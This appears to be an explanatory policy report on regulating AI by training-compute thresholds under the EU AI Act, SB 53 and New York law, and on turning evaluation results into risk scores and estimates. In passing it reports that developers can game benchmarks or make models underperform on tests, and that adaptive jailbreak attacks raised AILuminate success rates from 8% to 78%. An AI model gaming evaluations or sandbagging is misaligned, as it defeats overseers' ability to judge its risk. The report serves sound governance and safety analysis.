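The number of parameters cancels out. For Model A, which was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the limit is 1.1 trillion tokens, and it would be the same for a model a hundred times larger trained on the same data. A company that freezes nearly all the parameters performs about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so it could use up to about half as many tokens as the original training.

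The Commission expects few current modifications to use more than a third of the original model's training compute. AllenAI's preference tuning of Tülu used less than 1/20,000 of that threshold. A company that exceeds the threshold has a provider's ordinary duties only for its modification. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

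A company often doesn't know the original's training compute. If it also can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, if it is any other general-purpose model

The second value rests on the 10²³ criterion, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described as current in July 2026.

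These default values are strict. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its developer never disclosed this. A modification of 10²³ FLOP is 2% of the original, far below a third, but three times the substitute value. The company that made the modification would have a provider's duties because the original developer didn't disclose its figure. The company can avoid this by making its own estimate, so the default at least gives it a reason to look for the real figure.

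The Commission first considered fixed limits for everyone. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models, a third of the draft's lower threshold, and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for systemic-risk models. If the original model was below 10²⁵ FLOP but the original and the modification together exceeded that amount, the company modifying it would take on the systemic-risk duties, provided it could be expected to know the original's compute. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model for systemic risk.

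The final guidelines dropped that rule, which leaves a gap. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is then modified with another 2 × 10²⁴. If the original provider makes the modification, it adds the two, gets 1.1 × 10²⁵ and has to notify the Commission. If another company does the same training, the modification is only 22% of the original, so under the one-third criterion that company does not count as a provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that the one-third limit applies only to outside companies and that any modification by the original provider is part of the same model. It can be hard to tell who is making the modification when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own online service. The Commission suggests that the answer may depend on who controls the model's parameters.

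California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that did not become law, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 instead adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. Read literally, it sets no minimum size for a modification. Under SB 53, a company that used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have a frontier model of 2.02 × 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, the same company would not count as a provider, because the fine-tuning used only 1% of the original model's compute.

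## Whether training compute can stand for capability

The EU, California and New York may count different operations, but they use the total for the same purpose. They take it as a sign of what a model can do, and so of how much harm it could cause. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. With a given training method, more compute produces a more capable model.
2. Developers who work at the same time get about as much capability from the same compute.
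3. The capability that a given amount of compute buys changes slowly, or at least predictably.
4. A more capable model could do more harm.
5. Therefore a threshold in operations picks out the models that could do the most harm.

There is good evidence that more training compute makes models more capable. The assumptions about efficiency are much weaker, because developers differ in how well they use compute and estimates of how fast their methods improve vary widely.

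### A cheap test before the expensive ones

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter to decide which models a regulator should look at. Tests of a model's capabilities would then determine which safety measures its developer has to take.

Training compute suits a first filter, which has to be easy to measure and available early. A developer can estimate it in time to protect the model from theft during training, and a cloud company can check the figure. A developer might be able to make a model do badly on a particular test, but it can't lower compute without losing capability unless it changes its method. Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold spares most start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵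 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental.

Regulators already use similar filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it asks for a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of what those users do on them.

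Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 30 for testing, including nine of the dangerous ones. Developers have to run some unnecessary tests on 21 harmless models but avoid them for the other 969. The serious error is that nobody tests the tenth dangerous model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that judging models by their actual risks, as some critics want, would require testing every model, which many start-ups could not afford.

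How much error is tolerable depends on what the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register a model has almost no downside, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Heim and Koessler think the EU's duties to reduce risks and secure the model may go beyond what a filter should trigger. But they note that a provider can argue for an exemption, and that the code of practice can match the measures to test results.

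### From operations to capability

The evidence that compute matters comes mainly from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that describe how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as compute rises. Regulators care about harm, however, and Heim and Koessler describe three imperfect links between compute and risk. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. For example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

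Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, skip the loss and relate compute directly to test results. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness of the curve. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and gives 50% when C equals D. Few models were tested on every benchmark, but enough were tested on several for the fit to place every model on a single scale. The fitted capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

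To see what compute adds, they compared models that a developer had trained with the same recipe in different sizes. For such a family they expect a straight line:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Capability can be modelled as k ln(F) + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the method. There was enough data to estimate k for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and it averaged 0.168. At that rate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This supports the claim that more compute raises capability when the method stays the same, though only for twelve models from one company.

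A single score also leaves out information a regulator might want. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects that scaling laws hold up only for the loss and predict particular abilities poorly. Code generation has improved fairly regularly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. Heim and Koessler concede much of this, noting that performance on some tasks fell for a while as models grew and that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. A regulator can thus expect a larger run of the same kind to produce a better model overall, but can't infer from 10²⁵ operations whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack. Hooker adds that no government had scientifically justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number.

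### Developers with unequal methods

Hooker wrote her essay while she was head of the research lab at Cohere, an AI developer. Cohere also published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay. Her best-known evidence is a list of small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters.

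But these comparisons use parameter counts, and the laws set thresholds in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations for the Llama model and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only five times the compute. That is still a large gap for models released seven months apart. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would have covered Falcon but not Llama 3 8B, the stronger model.

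The same amount of compute also produces different levels of capability in different fields. Hooker notes that multilingual models need more compute and biology models need much less. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, therefore set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times that much compute without any obvious increase in danger. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set.

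Transformer replied to such examples that the best language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even if many large models are mediocre. The best models also tend to arrive in waves, and Transformer lists GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 as having roughly equal capability and similar compute. A filter for new dangers mainly needs to catch the most capable models, and a compute threshold near the top would catch the whole wave.

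The reply was reasonable in 2024, but models released in 2025 weakened it. Epoch AI has found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. At their average k of 0.168, a developer that didn't improve its method would need about 28 times the compute to gain that much (e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28). The highest and lowest values of k among the Llama families give 16 and 106 times. Part of GPT-5's lead comes from its long reasoning before it answers.

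Both models were almost certainly trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's threshold would have covered both. But a threshold between their compute totals would have covered only the less capable model.

### Effective compute

One remedy is to adjust the count for the quality of the method:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is the compute that a reference method would have needed for the same performance, divided by the compute the developer used. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and last year's standard method would have needed six times as much to match it. The model's effective compute relative to that method is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk even though the raw count is below it.

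The multiplier is much harder to determine than the other conversion factors in this reference. Heim and Koessler write that a regulator would have to decide which measure of performance to use, when to take it, and which prompting techniques to allow. Loss is smooth and easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Benchmarks are a better guide, but scores can jump and developers can game them. Nobody can measure the multiplier before training, and publishing it would show competitors how good a company's methods are. Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation for the time being, though they think a good version could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

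Estimates of the multiplier's growth rate show why. The last column of the table applies each rate to the run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the method from a year earlier as the reference.

| Estimate | What it compares | Fall in compute needed, per year | Effective compute of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
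| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ (4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶) |
| MIRI, median | Least compute needed for a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| MIRI, weighted mean | The same | About 60 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from a scaling law in which a model's loss depends on its parameters and training tokens. It lets each parameter and token count for more each year, and finds the growth rates that best fit the published results. It estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the paper's contributors calls that assumption clearly false and reports a critic's argument that the true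 growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues instead use the formula for C above. If k stays fixed and the method improves by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). For the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the factor is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The first Llama family implies a factor of 5, Llama 2 a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the last figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. If they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rises to 9.

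MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls once some model has reached it. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach that score. This catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer can train on the output of models that already have the ability. Catch-up is the relevant rate for predicting how soon small developers will be able to match today's best models.

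The figure of 60 depends heavily on one trend line. Slopes in the full post range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, and the steepest is based on six record-setting models from less than seven months of 2025. Without that line, and with the author's other weights unchanged, the mean drops from 57 to about 25. The median of 16 is the better figure to quote because such outliers hardly affect it. The author's forecast was 20, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. A commenter who called the method unreliable agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up and predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

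*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three estimates that are all equivalent to progress by a factor of about three or four a year. One is the eight-month halving time, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the prices of open models. Epoch AI's survey of the literature found a much wider range of estimates, from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. Its author guesses 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns that his guess could change from one day to the next.

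Developers tried using effective compute before any regulator did. Heim and Koessler thought it suited companies better than regulators, since a company knows its own methods. They cited safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that used it to decide when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's after every twofold increase. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised their policies, so these multiples may no longer apply.

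The choice of estimate would have changed how often such a policy required tests. If a company kept its raw compute constant, its effective compute would grow fourfold in 15 months at a rate of 3x per year, in six months at 16x and in four months at 60x.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They wanted to know which inventions were responsible for the fall from 2012 to 2023, which at 2.8 times a year compounds to about 22,000 times.

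They first changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from switching to the Transformer, gave a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total reduction at this scale stayed below 100-fold.

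Their proposed explanation is that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. They compared it with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

This is what a scaling law would predict if the two designs improve at different speeds. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −α, with a larger α for the new method. The new method then saves a factor of

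f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α(old) ÷ α(new))

where C is the compute that the old method would need. If the two exponents are equal, the power is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If the old exponent is three-quarters of the new one, the saving grows with the fourth root of compute, so a run 10,000 times larger saves ten times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to typical runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and training data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included for a factor of 2.6. The combined factor of about 3,360 is well short of 22,000, but much closer than the figure from small models.

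The multiplier also depends on the reference method. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts design, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with a constant twofold saving over a dense Transformer, and then trains larger models every year. The multiplier stays at two relative to a dense Transformer but grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, although the developer has invented nothing new. If the multipliers were taken at face value, a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would count as 2.6 × 10²² relative to the dense Transformer, below the EU's lowest threshold, and as about 4.4 × 10²⁵ relative to the LSTM, above the threshold for systemic risk.

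If these results hold for large models, no single number can convert raw compute into effective compute. A regulator would need to name a reference method and publish a curve that gives a multiplier for each amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a related problem in older work on image recognition, where the measured gain from better methods depended on the benchmark and target score that researchers chose. Better methods seemed to matter little when the target was easy, because old models soon reached it with extra compute, but they seemed to explain nearly everything when the target was so hard that old models might have needed almost unlimited compute.

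However, the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the curves have to be extrapolated over several orders of magnitude of compute to reach the models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues report that their main conclusion holds when the gap between the exponents changes by 25%. They did not test the effect of better training data, which might explain much of the progress. The Epoch AI author thinks it does, and gives the example of distillation, with which DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance using 3% of the training compute. He also notes that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods would not explain. If data are the main cause, the multiplier might differ between abilities, depending on what each developer put into its training set.

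### Capability added after pre-training

Researchers also express the value of a single improvement in terms of training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. If prompting a model to reason step by step raises its score as much as multiplying training compute by five would have, the gain is 5.

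Heim and Koessler cite gains from techniques applied after pre-training that are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model pre-trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore perform like one pre-trained with 2 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These techniques often take very little compute, as in AllenAI's preference tuning of Tülu, so counting their operations would not reveal the gain in capability.

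Both sides of the debate use this range. Hooker takes it as evidence that a compute threshold measures the wrong thing. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe that stage, and would lower the threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements. This works if the improvements help all models about equally, because the models' ranking by capability then stays roughly the same. Heim and Koessler doubted that these improvements would let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, and some techniques do work better on larger models. But their doubt is hard to reconcile with the comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

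Reasoning models made training compute a less reliable stand-in for capability. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to these models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though each answer costs much more. Some of that gain comes from inference, the computing a model does when it is used, which none of the thresholds include. For example, a commenter on the MIRI post gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index scores as 50 with extended reasoning and 41 without. Training compute can't account for the difference, because both scores come from the same trained model.

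A rough calculation shows how little compute a user needs to increase a model's capability through extra inference, compared with training. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 30 billion parameters uses 6 × 10¹³ operations to write 1,000 tokens. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one hard problem takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training a model of that size might take 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than three million times as many. Extra inference is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but someone who needs the answers to a few dangerous questions can afford it.

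*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a model below a training compute threshold could become as powerful as those above it by using more inference compute, which "threatens to break this entire approach" of setting thresholds. It reproduces results in which performance kept rising as inference compute grew 10,000-fold. But it notes that a model must be able to use the extra compute, and that one at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. How far inference compute can substitute for training compute therefore depends on the model and the task.

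Adding inference to the total would create a new problem, because the total would depend on how people use the model. A provider can state its training compute once, but inference compute varies between customers, since one may ask for a quick answer and another may run the same model for a week. A regulator could set a second, lower training threshold for models that benefit strongly from inference, but it would have to test models to find out which ones do.

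### From capability to harm

In general, a more capable model could plausibly do more harm. A model that can find flaws in software can help an attacker, and people will rely on a capable model in more important settings, so its failures will matter more. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that more capable models are also more accurate and may be harder to trick, and that nobody knows which effect is larger.

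*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as a better proxy for risk than training compute, and as easier to evaluate than risk itself. But harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well others can defend themselves. The same model might help a hospital repair its software or help a criminal break into it. Hooker points out that two models can also have the same compute and similar abilities when only one has had safety training. Estimating risk from test results requires further assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

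Some harms don't require a highly capable model. Hooker notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but that both effects occur in models trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Transformer accepts that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual images. Heim and Koessler would address many such harms with rules on how people use AI or rules that apply to every general-purpose model. Most of the AI Act's duties are already rules of one of these two kinds.

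Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that a government cares about, and would audit the top 5 to 10% of each year's models. She compares this relative cutoff to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves as incomes change. The index would catch an efficient model trained with little compute, if someone has tested it. It would also guarantee auditors a steady number of cases to learn from.

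But most of the index would be unavailable before training. A regulator would also need test results for all the models to find the top tenth, though a filter is meant to make testing every model unnecessary. And a developer planning a run could not know whether its model would be audited, because that would depend partly on what other companies released that year.

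## Turning test results into risk scores and risk estimates

Heim and Koessler would use training compute only to choose which models a regulator should look at, and would use tests for the rest of the assessment. Someone still has to convert a test result, such as "the model solved 22 of 40 hacking exercises", into a risk score, which ranks a hazard on a set scale, or a risk estimate, which is the probability or expected amount of harm.

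Risk scores and risk estimates support different arithmetic. A hazard with an 8% chance of happening is twice as likely as one with a 4% chance, and multiplying the chance by the damage gives an expected loss. A hazard that scores 8 out of 10 ranks above one that scores 4, but it needn't be twice as likely or twice as bad. Incidents can also show that an estimate was wrong, but no number of them would refute a score of 8. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance and forty of them happen, the estimates were much too low.

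### How categories become a number

Security teams rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. An assessor picks a category for each of several questions, such as whether an attacker needs physical access, and a formula turns the answers into a score. In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one component is

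impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. V depends on the attacker's route and is 0.85 over the internet, 0.62 from a neighbouring network, 0.55 with local access and 0.2 with physical access. K, P and U describe how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. For the easiest attacks they are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85.

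Suppose one flaw lets anyone on the internet read all of a system's data but change nothing. Its impact is 3.60 and its exploitability is 3.89, so it scores 7.5. A second flaw requires local access but gives the attacker complete control. Its impact is 5.87 and its exploitability is 2.52, so it scores 8.4, and a team that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first will fix it before the other.

The order depends on the number chosen for local access. The categories only rank local access as easier for an attacker than physical access and harder than access from a neighbouring network, so any value between 0.2 and 0.62 would preserve that ranking. With 0.3 instead of 0.55, the second flaw would score 7.3 and drop below the first.

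*Towards Improving CVSS*, a 2018 paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, objected that nobody had justified the formula formally or with data, and that many organisations treat a severity score as if it measured risk. FIRST dropped the formula in version 4.0, published in 2023. It sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare them. This gives the scores a better basis, but they still only rank flaws by severity. FIRST offers a separate system that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

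### Two hazards in the wrong order

A risk matrix is a simpler way to score risk. The assessor assigns a hazard's probability and severity to one of a few bands each, then reads the rating from a grid. The smallest useful matrix has two bands for each. In an example with invented limits, a yearly probability is high above 50%, and damage is high above €50 million. A hazard is rated High if both are high, Medium if only one is, and Low if neither is.

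| | Yearly probability | Damage | Matrix rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 35% | €40 million | Low | €14 million |
| Hazard B | 70% | €5 million | Medium | €3.5 million |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is four times as large. Someone who worries more about big losses than small ones would have even more reason to start with A.

Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* shows that this can happen to a whole list of hazards. Both hazards above lie on a line where the probability (as a fraction) plus the damage (in hundreds of millions) equals 0.75. Every Low hazard on that line has an expected loss of at least €12.5 million, and every Medium one has less. A manager who used the matrix to choose between them would do worse than one who chose at random. Cox found the problem most serious when frequent hazards tend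 to be mild and rare ones severe. This pattern is common and plausibly holds for AI, where small frauds are frequent and catastrophes are hypothetical.

Finer bands are of limited help because AI hazards vary so widely in probability and damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-level matrix that other researchers have proposed for AI, with bands that span orders of magnitude. If one cell covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and damage from €10 million to €100 million, expected losses within it range from €100,000 to €10 million. Two hazards in that cell would get the same rating even if one had 100 times the expected loss of the other.

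### A safety grade with a moving reference

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, grades chatbots on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. As *AILuminate* (2025) explains, MLCommons sends a system a set of prompts about hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. A group of evaluator models then labels each answer as violating or not. The score is the share of violating answers, and most grades depend on how it compares with a reference:

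ratio = system's share of violating answers ÷ reference share

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse score of the two as the reference. At least two such systems therefore always get Good or better. The last two columns of the table use invented reference shares.

| Grade | Condition | If the reference is 2% | If the reference is 1% |
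|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Share of at most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Ratio of at most 0.5 | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 to 3% | 0.5 to 1.5% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to 3 | 3 to 6% | 1.5 to 3% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

A system with 2% violating answers is Good against the first reference but only Fair against the second, even though its answers are the same. MLCommons intends this, because it wants expectations to rise as small open systems improve. Grading this way suits a buyer comparing products this year, but if a law required a Good grade, its limit would change whenever someone released a better small model.

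The evaluators are the largest known source of error. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they also flag many harmless answers, and the resulting error band can span several grades. *AILuminate* points out that the reference has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. Some of the effect remains because false alarms pull every ratio towards 1, which favours systems that are worse than the reference and penalises those that are better. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are violations, compared with 0.5% of the reference's. The true ratio is 2, which is graded Fair. If the evaluators catch every violation and also flag 1% of the harmless answers, the measured shares are 1.99% and 1.50%, so the ratio falls to 1.33 and the grade rises to Good.

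The grade is also a poor estimate of the probability of harm. Each answer is marked only as violating or not, so a mild violation counts as much as a grave one. Contractors wrote the prompts as single messages, so the test leaves out hazards that need a longer conversation. It also leaves out expert attackers. A company that MLCommons commissioned to study adaptive attacks raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of refinement. So a system's violation rate under a fixed set of prompts is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from it.

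More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the flaws of the consortium's earlier benchmark before this version came out. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading their users, reports that many more failure modes emerged in the following months. MLCommons keeps secret the rule that combines the evaluators so that developers can't tune their systems to it, but this also makes the grade harder for outsiders to check.

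### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that writes guidance on software security, extends CVSS to AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Its reasoning is that a flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on its own. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts from the CVSS score and fills part of the gap up to 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AI score = (CVSS + uplift) × M

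F is the sum of ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for features such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and M on how well the operator has guarded against it. If the assessor has no better information, T is 0.97, the value used when someone has shown that an attack works, and M is 1, the value used when there are no effective safeguards.

Take an invented flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent with an F of 7.

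| Assumption | AI score | Severity band |
|---|---|---|
| Both defaults | 8.4 | High |
| No known exploit (T = 0.5) | 6.8 | Medium |
| Partial safeguards (M = 0.83) | 7.0 | High |
| Strong safeguards (M = 0.67) | 5.6 | Medium |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. OWASP argues that an attack on an agent is often just a piece of text, so little time passes between a demonstration and a real attack. Operators who want a lower score have to produce evidence of their safeguards, which gives them a reason to test those safeguards.

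The lowest value of M, 0.67, has less support. OWASP calls it a provisional figure that its designers agreed on, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well safeguards work. When safeguards count as strong, this value reduces even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw can be rated High or Critical, even if criminals are exploiting it. OWASP also describes the CVSS score as a floor to which the formula adds, but strong safeguards can bring the final score below it. OWASP's own example of a hijacked coding agent has a CVSS score of 9.4 but would score 6.6 with strong safeguards.

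OWASP tells users not to average scores or treat decimal differences within a band as meaningful, because a one-point gap may not mean the same between 5 and 6 as between 9 and 10. This is good advice, but the formula is inconsistent with it, since subtracting a CVSS score from 10 and multiplying the remainder only makes sense if those gaps are comparable. The formula also weights the ten features equally, so an agent that remembers past sessions gets as much uplift as one that can act in critical systems without approval.

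The score still helps teams sort their work. OWASP explains that a CVSS score can rise from 2.1 to 7.1, which shows a team that the danger comes from the agent's freedom rather than the flaw, so restricting the agent will help more than a patch. A risk estimate would have to include how often such an attack is likely to succeed and how much loss it would cause.

### A risk model, step by step

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, build estimates of this kind for cyberattacks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a scenario in which criminals trick an employee of a large company into letting them in, install malware and steal money or data. The expected yearly damage is

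actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The attack succeeds only if all three steps work, so its chance of success is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In the table, the 25% for malware without AI comes from the SaferAI study, as do 30% and 65%, which are the ends of the study's range for attackers with AI. The other numbers in the table are invented.

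| Factor | Without AI | With AI, low | With AI, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of getting in | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the malware works | 25% | 30% | 65% |
| Chance of reaching the goal | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per successful attack | €3 million | €3 million | €4.5 million |
| Expected yearly damage | €60 million | €72 million | €702 million |

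To save time, an analyst could skip the two right-hand columns and apply a default multiplier. A multiplier of 2, which assumes that AI doubles the damage, gives a total of €120 million. That figure is easy to compare across models, but it doesn't show which factor AI is assumed to change, and nobody can check a doubling of "damage" against evidence about malware. The multipliers implied by the table run from 1.2 to 11.7. If a regulator had set a limit of €500 million a year, the default estimate would be far below it and the highest estimate well above it.

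The extremes are unlikely, since they need every factor to be at its lowest or highest value at once. Analysts therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle result is about €225 million. The chance of exceeding €500 million is then under 1% if the factors vary independently, and about 15% if they rise and fall together. They may well move together, because a model that writes better malware probably also attracts more criminals. The estimated chance of a rare outcome can therefore depend heavily on how the factors are assumed to be related, which their ranges don't show.

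### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Nobody has good data on how much AI adds to each factor, so SaferAI asked experts. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, the experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human team needed 7 minutes for the easiest of these tasks and 5.5 hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the chance that criminals using a language model would succeed with their malware if that task was the hardest the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task for a first estimate, a discussion and a revised estimate.

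The estimates averaged 30 to 35% for models available at the time and ranged from 40 to 65% for a model that could solve all of Cybench. They come from very few people, since only seven of the twenty experts invited answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two for misreading them. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with every task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

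The experts held their discussions in two groups, and most of the uncertainty at the upper end came from a disagreement between them. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than exercises, so solving exercises proves little. On the fourth task, group A's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, and group B's were both 33%. In the invented model above, with the other factors unchanged, AI adds €19 million a year using group B's estimate and €80 million using group A's average.

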